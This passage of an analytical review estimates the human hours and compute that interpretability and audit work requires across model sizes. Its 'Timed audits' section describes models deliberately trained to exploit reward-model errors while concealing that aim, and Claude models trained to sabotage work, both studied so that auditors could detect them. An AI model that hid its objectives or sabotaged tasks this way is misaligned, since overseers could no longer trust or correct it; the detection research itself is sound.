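The most useful figures come from Lindsey and colleagues, who used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They write that a trained analyst can sometimes spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Validation can take longer. These times apply to prompts where the method worked, about a quarter of those they tried.

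Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) repeat the figure in a stronger form in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. Citing Lindsey and colleagues, they write that fully annotating a graph can take one to two researcher-hours. But a full annotation involves much more than a clear overall picture. Patel and colleagues automated the grouping of features and compared their results with 15 graphs annotated by hand. On average, the annotators had put about 34 features into six or seven groups. Similar graphs that Patel and colleagues generated themselves had about 585 features after pruning. The annotators may have started from smaller graphs, but if theirs were that size, they grouped only about 6% of the features.

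The figure also appears in a paper on a different model. Patel and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B, but the one to two hours refer to Haiku. Someone who collected estimates from both papers could conclude that the two models take equally long to analyse, even though only one group made an estimate.

Both papers describe the time for a graph that works out. To estimate the time for each success, one has to add the time spent on failures. Let p be the share of prompts that succeed, r the hours spent reading a successful graph, v the hours spent validating it, and f the hours spent on a failed prompt before giving up. For every success there are (1 − p)/p failures, so the expected time per success is

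H = r + v + f · (1 − p)/p

Lindsey and colleagues tried to run validation experiments only after identifying a case study of interest, so v appears once. At a success rate of one in four, there are three failures per success. The table uses 1.5 hours for r, the middle of the published range, and 2 hours for v, which is an assumption because there is no published figure for validation time.

| Time spent on each failed prompt | 1 in 2 succeed | 1 in 4 succeed | 1 in 10 succeed |
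|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.7 hours | 4.0 hours | 5.0 hours |
| 1 hour | 4.5 hours | 6.5 hours | 12.5 hours |
| 2 hours | 5.5 hours | 9.5 hours | 21.5 hours |
| 4 hours | 7.5 hours | 15.5 hours | 39.5 hours |

For Haiku, this gives 4 to about 16 hours per success, depending almost entirely on how long the analysts spent on each failed prompt. That choice also affects comparisons between models. A model on which one prompt in ten succeeds takes only 25% more time per success than a model on which one in four does if analysts give up after ten minutes, but about two and a half times as much if they give up after four hours. Spending longer on each prompt should also raise the success rate.

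Even the larger estimates leave out a lot of work. Lindsey and colleagues call their software for exploring graphs essential, because they found the raw graphs not particularly useful, but they warn that it takes some time to master. People also had to train the CLT, choose the prompts and simplify the results into publishable diagrams. A case study usually needs several prompts as well. In about half of the rhyming poems they investigated, the researchers found features for words that Haiku was planning to use. For the other half, they could not tell whether Haiku had made no plan or the CLT had failed to capture the plan.

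The preparatory work adds fewer hours per prompt when more people share the tools. By August 2025, users had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs for a few small open models on Neuronpedia, according to a review published there by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others. Outsiders cannot use Haiku's CLT, so the work of building it benefits far fewer analysts. A small open model could therefore take fewer hours per explained prompt, even if its graphs took just as long to read.

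Lindsey and colleagues think the preparation is worthwhile because the alternative is to guess a mechanism and test it. The time this takes is roughly the number of guesses multiplied by the time per test, so a mechanism that is hard to guess and test takes very long to find. They expect mechanisms to become harder to predict as models grow more capable. That is a plausible reason for human hours to rise with model size, at least for analysts who work by guessing, but Lindsey and colleagues did not time anyone using either approach.

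### Reading more of the graph

The time an analyst spends on a graph also depends on how much of it they read. The table below adds rough reading times to the four sizes of Ameisen and colleagues' acronym graph. These times are based on an assumed two minutes per node, which puts the default graph at a little under two hours. The last column divides the additional reading time by the gain in completeness.

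| Nodes | Completeness | Reading time | Extra reading per added percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 | 0.9 hours | |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 | 1.8 hours | 5 minutes |
| 137 | 0.83 | 4.6 hours | 13 minutes |
| 236 | 0.87 | 7.9 hours | 50 minutes |

On these assumptions, reading the largest graph would take about six hours longer than reading the default one. Two groups that each reported "one graph analysed" could differ ninefold in reading time. The group that read only 27 nodes would still have covered 58% of the influence that completeness measures, so its analysis might look nearly as thorough in a published paper.

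Reading time probably doesn't grow in exact proportion to the number of nodes. Ameisen and colleagues found features near the input and output easiest to label, because they respond to particular tokens or promote them. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and labelling one can mean checking which other features it connects to. A pruned graph often has tens of thousands of connections, so the time needed to follow them could grow faster than the number of nodes. But Lindsey and colleagues often saw the same feature active at many neighbouring tokens with similar connections, and an analyst needs to label such a feature only once.

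Completeness also overstates how much the analyst has understood, because it counts every node left in the graph, whether or not anyone can interpret it. The published diagrams are even simpler than the graph. They show only the parts that the researchers considered most noteworthy and leave out necessary but dull ones, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, so we don't know how much of it was explained in the published hours.

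The same pruning threshold can also leave very different amounts for an analyst to read. At a threshold of 0.7, Ameisen and colleagues' acronym graph had 27 nodes, while Patel and colleagues were left with about 585 features on Gemma 2 2B. The prompts and dictionaries differed. Patel and colleagues used single-layer transcoders, which tend to repeat the same concept across layers. The reading load could therefore differ by a factor of 20 even if the two models worked the same way.

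### Labels that change with checking

Ameisen and colleagues labelled features from samples of text. For addition, they had an unusual chance to check these labels against all 10,000 sums, and they found numerous mistakes.

In one case, a feature responded when one of the numbers being added ended in 6 and the other in 9, but the researchers had taken it for "the sum ends in 5" because numbers ending in 5 tended to follow it in the text samples. Both labels fit the samples, since 6 plus 9 ends in 5. But among the 10,000 sums, 1,000 end in 5, while only 200 add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, in either order. A feature for sums ending in 5 would also mean that the model had already worked out the last digit in general. The real feature is one entry in a lookup table, which feeds into later features that represent the sum. An analyst with the wrong label would think the model had the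 result one step earlier than it does.

They also struggled to tell apart features that represent a number's approximate size at different levels of precision. Some features seemed to respond only to certain numbers because those numbers were common in the text samples.

Follow-up experiments on the sum 36 + 59 had a similar effect. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. This suggested that the model was now adding the remaining 9 to itself, which gives a last digit of 8. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. Stopping after the first experiment would have saved analysts time, but they would have reported a simple explanation that the second experiment didn't support.

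With extra time, an analyst can therefore change a label or reject an explanation that seemed to work, as well as become more confident in an existing label. A team that measured its productivity by features labelled per hour would appear more productive if it spent less time checking its labels.

Labels are easier to check for some tasks than for others, which could bias comparisons between models. Exhaustive checks are possible for addition and similar tasks, which researchers often choose when they study small models. No such check exists for most of what people want to know about large models. Ameisen and colleagues wonder how much worse their labeling errors must be for the dozens of slightly different features related to refusing a request. An hour spent on refusal in a large model probably yields less reliable labels than an hour spent on arithmetic in a small one, because of the task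 rather than the model's size. They still found that even imperfect labels revealed significant structure in the graphs, so the errors matter more for the details of a mechanism than for its outline.

Validation time depends just as much on how strict the validation is. Ameisen and colleagues usually altered whole groups of features and checked whether the effects went in the expected direction. They typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They describe their validation as very coarse, and their graphs contain much finer predictions, about the effect of every feature on every other. Testing those one at a time would take far longer than the two hours assumed above.

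### Timed audits

Researchers have recorded human time more carefully in auditing games, where one group hides a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. Because the flaw is known in advance, a third party can grade the result. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and the researchers invented 52 errors that such a model might make, such as giving high scores to recipes containing chocolate. They taught Haiku about all 52 errors, trained it to exploit 47 of them, and trained it never to reveal why it behaved this way. Haiku also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, so the researchers concluded that it had a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

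Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to errors in reward models and list the errors. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

In the best-performing of four teams, one researcher found the crucial training documents after 90 minutes of work. That is the time to find the documents rather than to complete the audit, and a typical team probably took longer. The researcher gave the model a prompt about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and searched through the active SAE features. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data with the same words was equally effective, so the 90-minute figure is weak evidence about interpretability.

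The SAE did help from a harder starting point, where an auditor knows only that the model put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the data for that recipe turns up more recipes, but some of the SAE features active while the model writes it relate to errors in reward models. Nobody timed auditors who started from this point. Anthropic concludes that it does not yet know whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

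The failure of the team without training data may be the most important detail for comparisons between models. Because there was only one such team, bad luck or less skill could also explain the failure, but Anthropic considers access to the data to have been crucial. Outsiders usually have neither the data nor the weights of the largest commercial models, so they would need more hours, or fail more often, on these models even if size made no difference.

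In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave one person two hours to decide which of five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were saboteurs. They had trained three of the five to sabotage work at Anthropic. An automated agent had already tested all five, producing about 2,100 transcripts. The person, who also does this job in Anthropic's real audits, classified all five correctly.

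The audit examined only the models' behaviour, so the time it took does not directly measure how long circuit analysis takes. The audit does show how much the human contributed. The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, and the auditor found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The auditor had to do this only because the two harmless models also behaved somewhat badly. Treutlein and colleagues write that the agent would have succeeded alone if the saboteurs had been compared with the ordinary version of Sonnet 4.5. The human time needed therefore depended on which other models were in the test.

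The two audits also involved different tasks, so comparing their times could easily mislead readers about whether larger models are quicker to audit. Finding the training data took 90 minutes for one version of Haiku, and the auditors had to discover an unknown aim that the model was trained to conceal. Classifying five versions of Sonnet, the larger model line, took at most two hours, or 24 minutes each, but the auditor only had to answer a yes-or-no question about models that made no attempt to hide.

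### Whether the reports show a trend with model size

| Study | Subject model | Human time | What people achieved in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues, 2023 | Chinchilla 70B | Not stated | 45 components located, one group partly explained |
| Lindsey and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1–2 hours, plus validation | The overall picture for one prompt, when the method works |
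| Anthropic, 2025 | A version of Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90 minutes | The key training documents found |
| Treutlein and colleagues, 2026 | Five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Up to 2 hours | Five models classified |

These reports cannot establish whether circuit studies take more or fewer human hours as models get larger. The only model of known size has no reported hours, and Anthropic has not published the sizes of the models with reported hours. Only one of the reported times is for circuit analysis, and it is an informal estimate.

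More reports like these would not help much, because the studies differ in the behaviour they try to explain. The Neuronpedia review notes that the mechanisms found in small models are often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. Simpler behaviour probably takes less time to explain, so reported hours would rise with model size even if the same behaviour took equally long to explain in every model.

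The tools also changed between studies. Attribution graphs made it much quicker to trace a chain of features, but they hold attention patterns fixed, so they cannot explain why a head attends where it does. Lieberum and colleagues studied that step in Chinchilla, and it is missing from Haiku's graph for a multiple-choice question. It is also missing in an example from Ameisen and colleagues, where the model only has to repeat the name "Sally" after a second mention of "Aunt". Older methods had already explained how a two-layer model does this. Haiku's attribution graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not how the model located it. An analyst who used only the newer tool could spend hours on Haiku without reaching an explanation that was already available for a much smaller model.

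Growing skill has the opposite effect if teams practise on small models and then move to large ones. Suppose the time per graph falls by 20% each time a team doubles the number of graphs it has analysed. After 64 graphs, the team will need about a quarter of the time it needed for its first. If it then switches to a larger model whose graphs are twice as hard, its recorded time per graph will still be only about half what it was for the first graph.

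Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's review lists among its open problems the measurement that would settle this question: the time from observing a new behaviour in a model to finding and validating the correct explanation. The main obstacle is the number of cases needed. Researchers would need about 100 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 25% on one model and 10% on another, at the usual 5% significance level. At an hour and a half per prompt, that is 150 hours per model, or about a month of one analyst's time. Detecting a difference between 25% and 20% would take about 1,100 prompts per model, or most of a year's work for each.

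## Automation experiments: replacing human hours with model compute

A fair comparison of two models can take hundreds of analysed prompts, and few groups can spare an analyst for that long. Language models can now do much of this analysis, from labelling features to choosing and running experiments. The effort can then be measured in fees for model use or in GPU time, which are easier to record and equalize than human hours. But people still design the procedures and decide whether to trust the results, and they rarely record how long this takes.

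### Labelling features

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2. Their method has three steps, and most later labelling of SAE features follows the same pattern:

1. Run the subject model over a body of text and collect passages on which the neuron is active.
2. Show GPT-4 some of these passages, with the neuron's activity marked, and ask for a short explanation.
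3. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and some passages, and have it predict how active the neuron is at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

The third step, simulation, is the expensive one. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features with earlier methods would cost about $200,000, or 13 cents per feature. Its own pipeline would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 (about 0.1 cents per feature) or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (about 0.6 cents). Most of the saving came from replacing simulation with easier questions.

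Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) developed this pipeline further in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. For each feature, they showed Llama 3.1 70B forty passages of 32 tokens. They estimated that writing labels costs $200 per million features. That looks too low, because the passages alone would cost about $440 per million features at the token price implied by their other estimates.

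Either way, checking a label costs far more than writing it. In the check called detection, a language model reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some words marked and decides whether those are the words that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost per feature of each check on 100 passages:

| Check | With Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
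|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.59 cents | 5.5 cents |
| Fuzzing | 0.68 cents | 6.2 cents |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 3.6 cents | 31.5 cents |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 18.7 cents | $2.19 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs information that providers of the leading closed models did not offer. For a dictionary of 16 million features, the size of GPT-4's largest, writing the labels would cost $3,200 at the published rate. Checking them by fuzzing with Llama would add about $108,000, while checking them by token-by-token simulation with Claude would add about $35 million. Two groups could both report labelling and checking such a dictionary automatically, even if one had spent hundreds of times as much as the other.

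Labelling a feature costs the same for a small subject model as for a large one, so the total cost grows mainly with the number of features in the dictionary. The labels may still be worse for a large model. Paulo and colleagues point out that explaining what activates a feature requires the labelling model to approximate everything the subject model computed up to that point, which could be difficult if the subject model is very capable. They suggest that some features may remain easy to describe by their effect on the output.

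### How the budget determines the score

The label "stop" can get a high simulation score even if the feature is active only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Because checking for such errors with GPT-4 was too expensive, Gao and colleagues used an improved version of a method called Neuron to Graph. It takes a passage that activates the feature, finds the shortest ending that still activates it at least half as strongly, and tests which tokens in that ending can be replaced with wildcards. The resulting explanation is a set of short word patterns, which can express "don't stop" but not, for example, "a polite refusal". Gao and colleagues call the method much less expressive than English explanations. If larger models have more abstract features, as Ameisen and colleagues suspected of Claude 3.5 Haiku, this method will give them lower scores even where an English label would fit.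 Larger models would then look harder to interpret because the better check was too expensive to run.

More expensive checks do not always agree better with human ratings. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels and compared the ratings with the automated scores. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with the human ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). The cheapest check, which compares numerical summaries of the label and the passages, costs about 0.05 cents per feature and had a correlation of only 0.32. Scores also depend on the scoring model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced higher simulation scores than Llama 70B for the same labels.

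The amount of text also affects which features get a label. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 30% of the features in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 features were active no more than 200 times, and 15% were never active. In a dictionary with 16,000 features for the same model, about 10% were active so rarely. Text that more closely resembled the dictionary's training data reduced the problem. Still, a group that uses the same amount of text for every model and labels only features with enough examples will leave out a larger share of the features in larger dictionaries. These rare features may be the hardest to explain.

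Neuron labels that seem accurate can fail a stricter test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL by checking whether each neuron was active on all text that fit its label and on no other text. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little causal effect on how the model used the labeled concepts.

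### Grouping features in attribution graphs

After labelling the features in an attribution graph, someone has to group those that represent the same concept. Patel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to do this. It described each feature from five passages and the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorted the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigned the rest in batches of 50, merged equivalent groups and dropped irrelevant ones. The process cost about 5 cents for a graph pruned to 40–80 features and about 60 cents for one with about 585 features, compared with an hour or more of an analyst's time.

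Patel and colleagues compared the automated groups with the human ones on the 15 hand-annotated graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to find the group's one member among ten feature descriptions. It succeeded for 67% of the human groups and 93% of the automated ones. This test favours the pipeline, which formed its groups from the same kind of description, whereas human annotators also consider the prompt and the rest of the graph. In a second, fairer test, the model had to pick the five passages out of ten that activate features in the group, and its accuracy was 82% for human groups and 83% for automated ones.

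Neither test shows whether the groups describe the computation correctly. To check this, Patel and colleagues used 100 prompts with a known intermediate step, such as Texas in the prompt about Dallas. The pipeline produced a group for the intermediate state or country on 97 of them. On two of the other three, the graph contained features for the intermediate step but the pipeline missed them. On the third, the graph contained no such features. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. This is strong evidence that the method works on this task, but the researchers chose the task because they already knew its mechanism. When they tried arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the mechanism that earlier work had found.

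They also ran the pipeline on 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia sentences. GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each graph was, and the researchers read ten and presented two. In one, Gemma 2 2B predicted "Fork" after "the highway begins to follow the North". Many river features were active, although the text had not mentioned water. When the model continued the sentence, it named a fork of the Flathead River, which suggests it had been planning ahead.

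The success rate here is 20% if we count only the graphs people read, but 0.2% if we count all 1,000 the pipeline annotated. At 5 cents each, annotating them all would have cost about $50. Analysts working by hand spend time on every failed prompt, which limits how many they try. With automation, a group can cheaply try hundreds of prompts for each one it publishes. Published case studies could therefore become even less representative of how well researchers understand a model.

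### Probe prompting

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups features by how they respond to new prompts. A language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, and the software measures each feature's activity on all of them. Fixed rules then assign each feature a role. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" counts as a detector for that word. One that peaks on words such as "is" just before "Austin" counts as promoting "Austin". The process takes 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on one modest GPU, compared with the roughly two hours Birardi and Paulo cite for reading a graph by hand.

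A 2025 version tested the groups only with correlational measures, but the 2026 version also tests them causally. The researchers suppress the groups for one entity, amplify those for another, and check whether the model's answer changes to match. Only the Dallas graph had a human annotation to compare with the automated one. The automated groups changed the answer to Austin for 40 of the other 49 states and the human groups for 38, while random sets of features never did. The human condition still used the software's groups for the other state, because nobody had annotated those graphs. The human annotator used 21 features and the software 458, so the human groups would be much quicker to read.

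Across all pairs of US states, the automated groups redirected 73% of answers. The rate was 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters. A pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, after a search for the right strength. Controls with a similar search stayed below 8%. All four tasks involve recalling two linked facts, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of prompt.

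The running time of 14 to 24 minutes does not include the work of developing the rules. Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds by hand on pilot circuits and did not test how sensitive the results are to them. Some rules also depend on the subject model. For example, a feature can count as promoting an output only from layer 7 onwards, because the researchers had observed this pattern in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. The same rules could produce worse groups in a much deeper model because the layer numbers would no longer fit. Retuning the rules would fix this but would take more human effort.

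### Agents that choose their own experiments

Some language models now work as agents that plan and run a series of experiments by themselves. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such agents on 20 tasks. In each task, an agent searched the 131,072 features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B for the one that best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese or tax filing. It wrote test passages, looked at which features responded, and submitted one.

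| | Best agent | Expert-chosen features |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 65.8 | 85.6 |
| Telling the concept apart from similar text | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering the model's output towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |

The agents were nearly as good as experts at finding features that respond to a concept, but amplifying the agents' features changed the model's output much less than amplifying the experts' features. Scoring only the responses would therefore make automation look almost as good as expert analysis.

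Agents decided how long to search. Kimi K3 made about five tool calls per task and had the highest overall score, while Gemini 3.8 Flash made about 21 and came sixth. Across the ten agents, the published averages give a rank correlation of almost zero between tool calls and overall score, but Tan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between overall score and a general index of model capability. Any one agent might do better with more searching, but a limit on tool calls does little to equalize effort between studies that use different agents.

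Tan and colleagues also describe agents misreading their own results. Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature for Portuguese that had been more active on English than Portuguese in its own test. On another task, the same model correctly rejected a candidate feature for cats after finding that it also responded to "copycat" and "catalytic converter". Anyone relying on an agent's findings has to catch errors like the first one, so some of the human hours saved by automation are spent on checking.

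*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuits that researchers had already explained. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component it analysed, but its explanations were not consistently closer to the published ones than those the same model gave when it answered once from a fixed set of results.

The published explanations weren't fully reliable either. Researchers had described one attention head in a 160-million-parameter model as attending to the previous token. In a check on 150 passages, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that accurately described the head's behavior would lose points for disagreeing with the reference answer.

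Claude Opus 4.1 had also memorized at least one of the circuits during training, including which attention heads belong to it. This could bias comparisons between model sizes. Five of the six circuits come from models with fewer than half a billion parameters, and most well-known circuit explanations are for small models. An agent may therefore need fewer experiments on small models because its training data already described some of their circuits.

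How often agents succeed also depends on what researchers can pay. In *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), which covers scientific research in general, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 28% of its trials for a total of $6.91, while GPT-6 Astra solved 72% for $190.22. Astra cost about 28 times as much and succeeded 2.6 times as often. If interpretability follows a similar pattern, a laboratory that uses the most expensive agent on its own large model could easily report more success than an outside group that uses a cheap agent on a small one.

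### Falling prices

Equal dollar budgets can represent very different amounts of effort if the studies took place in different years. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell 13-fold per year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

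At that rate, $1,000 buys as much as $169,000 did two years earlier. If one group spent $1,000 interpreting a small model in 2024 and another spent $1,000 interpreting a large model in 2026, the second group could have done far more work, or used a much more capable model for the same work.

No single rate corrects for falling prices. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold per year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold per year on mathematics. They fell 75-fold per year just after a model first reached a given score, but 4.7-fold per year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 3.2-fold and 24.5-fold per year for two mathematics benchmarks, which would make the correction over two years 10-fold or 600-fold. None of the benchmarks measures how well a model labels features.

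The cost of labelling a feature has not clearly fallen. Patel and colleagues' pipeline cost about 0.1 cents per feature in 2026, five times the 0.02 cents that Paulo and colleagues reported in 2024, although the newer figure includes grouping. GPT-5 mini produced about 370 output tokens per feature, compared with about 30 in EleutherAI's 2024 pipeline. Some of these tokens were used for grouping, and many were probably reasoning before the answer. Researchers seem to have used lower token prices partly to buy more thorough work. Token budgets are therefore no more stable than dollar budgets, because the number of tokens used per feature and what a model can do with them have both changed.

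Cheaper models also make stricter checks affordable. If the price of simulation has fallen 13-fold per year, the work that EleutherAI priced at $200,000 in July 2024 would have cost less than $1,000 by September 2026. Gao and colleagues might no longer need their weaker check, but their published scores still depend on it. If researchers later use a stricter check on a larger model, it could score lower than an older, smaller one just because the new check catches more errors.

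### Repeatable runs and unrecorded preparation

Automation lets researchers run the same procedure on every model. With an open-weight explainer such as Llama 3.1 70B, they can fix the prompts, the number of passages and the stopping rule, then repeat the run years later, whatever compute costs by then. Closed models are less suitable because their providers change and withdraw them. Human analysts are also less consistent, since they become more skilled over time and tend to spend longer on hard cases. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on transcoder features and raw MLP neurons for the same 100 prompts to compare these two ways of breaking down the same model. Researchers could compare two model sizes similarly.

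However, a fixed procedure equalizes only the effort spent during the run, not the time people spent beforehand writing instructions, adjusting thresholds and choosing which cases to include. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) follows long handwritten instructions, which require it to stop before forming any hypothesis if a language model judges a feature unrelated to the topics under study. One setting also deletes such features from the list. The agent records each rejection, but readers would need those records to know what share of all the features it explained.

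If preparation helps every model equally, it matters less when researchers compare models than when they report a single score. Equal help is unlikely if they develop a procedure on only one model. Both methods for grouping features in attribution graphs were developed on Gemma 2 2B, so running them unchanged on a larger model would probably favour the smaller one. Researchers could measure this bias by developing a version of the procedure on each model and running both versions on both models. If each model scored higher with its own version, the size of that advantage would show how much of a reported difference could come from preparation.

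## Studies that hold effort fixed across models

If researchers hold analyst effort or computing constant across models, it cannot explain differences between the models' scores. The few studies that have done this held constant the number of answers from human participants, the number of passes through the model, or the settings of the dictionary. Keeping one of these constant often lets another vary.

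### Human experiments on vision models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine image models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. The models also differed in architecture, in training data (1 million or 400 million images) and in whether they had been trained to resist adversarial images.

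The researchers chose 84 units at random from each model. For each question, a participant saw the nine images that activated a unit most, the nine that activated it least, and two new images, then said which new image activated the unit more. In a second condition, the 18 reference images were replaced with synthetic ones optimized to activate the unit as strongly or as weakly as possible. For each model and condition, 63 participants answered 40 questions each, which gave 30 answers per unit. The project collected over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

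With natural reference images, participants got about 80% of the answers right on every model, and few of the differences between models were statistically significant. Participants did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers (ViTs), than on GoogLeNet, the oldest. They also did no better on models trained on more data. Synthetic images were less useful than natural ones on every model where the researchers tried them.

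Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units to detect a gap of 10 percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. In their pilot, the standard deviation of scores across units was 15 points. With 84 units per model, this gives the difference between two models a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points (1.96 × 15 × √(2/84)). The results therefore count against a large benefit from size, but a modest one remains possible. The models also span only a 13-fold range of sizes, and architecture varies along with size.

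The 80% scores depend on an easy test, since the new images were also among the most extreme for each unit. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models using less extreme images, starting with the 99th percentile of activation. Scores fell sharply with natural reference images and almost to chance with synthetic ones. A harder test might separate large models from small ones, but this follow-up did not test the effect of size because both models were versions of ResNet-50.

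When Zimmermann and colleagues made the synthetic pictures, they found that identical settings can make a comparison between models unfair. Earlier researchers had tuned the number of optimization steps and a diversity setting for GoogLeNet, and these values worked poorly on other models. The best values sometimes differed even between two units in the same layer. The team therefore used software to choose the settings for each unit, aiming for the most varied pictures that still activated the unit at least as strongly as any natural image. One batch of pictures took between 2 and 90 minutes on the same type of GPU, depending mostly on the width of the layer. Participants thus got explanations of comparable strength, but some units needed up to 45 times as much computing as others.

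Colin and colleagues, who had shown that participants could partly solve this test by elimination, designed two tasks without that shortcut. They tested SAE features instead of individual neurons. Participants saw a synthetic picture, nine images that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of where the feature was active. In the first task, they clicked on the part of a new image where they expected to find the feature. In the second, they described the feature in words.

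The clicking score is 50 for a spot with average activity and 100 for the most active spot. Descriptions got two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is a description's similarity to the activating images, measured with a separate model, and mismatched pairs scored 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The analysis covered 13,400 answers from 377 participants.

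| Model | Training | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement | Variance explained by SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 71% |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 72% |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 73% |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 82% |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 80% |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 90% |

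Every model except ViT-S is about the size of ViT-B, so the table mostly shows the effect of training. Among models of nearly equal size, clicking scores differed by up to 15 points. The only comparison of sizes is between ViT-S and ViT-B, which has about four times as many parameters. ViT-B scored 5.7 points higher on clicking, somewhat higher on agreement and the same on plausibility. The two models had the same kind of training and their SAEs explained almost the same share of the variance, which makes the comparison unusually clean. But it is only one pair, and the effect of size is much smaller than the effect of training. Anyone who compares a small model from one developer with a large model from another could easily mistake an effect of training for an effect of size.

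Colin and colleagues trained every SAE with 38 active features per image patch and ten times as many features as the model's width. The SAEs reconstructed between 71% and 90% of the variance, depending on the model. These differences do not explain the models' ranking, since SigLIP had the best reconstruction and nearly the lowest clicking score.

The evidence is clearer on which model did best than on how far apart the models were. When Colin and colleagues graded the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over the best general-purpose model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4. ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP.

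### How to spend a limited annotation budget

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that paying people to test all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. With a fixed budget, researchers who test more units must test each one less thoroughly.

Colin and colleagues studied this choice in a pilot on 80 neurons of DINOv2. They used the score from all the data, 0.5555, as the reference. They then simulated each smaller experiment 200 times, either keeping fewer neurons or keeping all 80 with less data on each.

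| Data kept | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 neurons | 0.5586 | 0.0291 |
| 30 neurons | 0.5541 | 0.0142 |
| 60 neurons | 0.5552 | 0.0057 |
| All neurons, 1 image, 1 trial each | 0.5475 | 0.0376 |
| All neurons, 1 image, 3 trials each | 0.5484 | 0.0278 |
| All neurons, 10 images, 1 trial each | 0.5509 | 0.0083 |

They concluded that results approach the reference faster when they add neurons than when they test each neuron more carefully, and in the main experiment they spread their budget over 545 to 1,305 features per model.

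The conclusion is right, but the simulated experiments require different numbers of answers. Zimmermann and colleagues had collected three answers on each of ten sets of images per unit. If the pilot did the same, 30 neurons with full data would take 900 answers, while 80 neurons with one answer per set would take 800. The second design had the smaller standard deviation (0.0083 against 0.0142), so with roughly the same number of answers, it was better to test more neurons with fewer answers each.

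A short calculation shows why. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true scores of a model's units, and τ the standard deviation of single answers about a unit's true score. With N units and r answers per unit, the variance of the model's average score is

σ²/N + τ²/(N · r)

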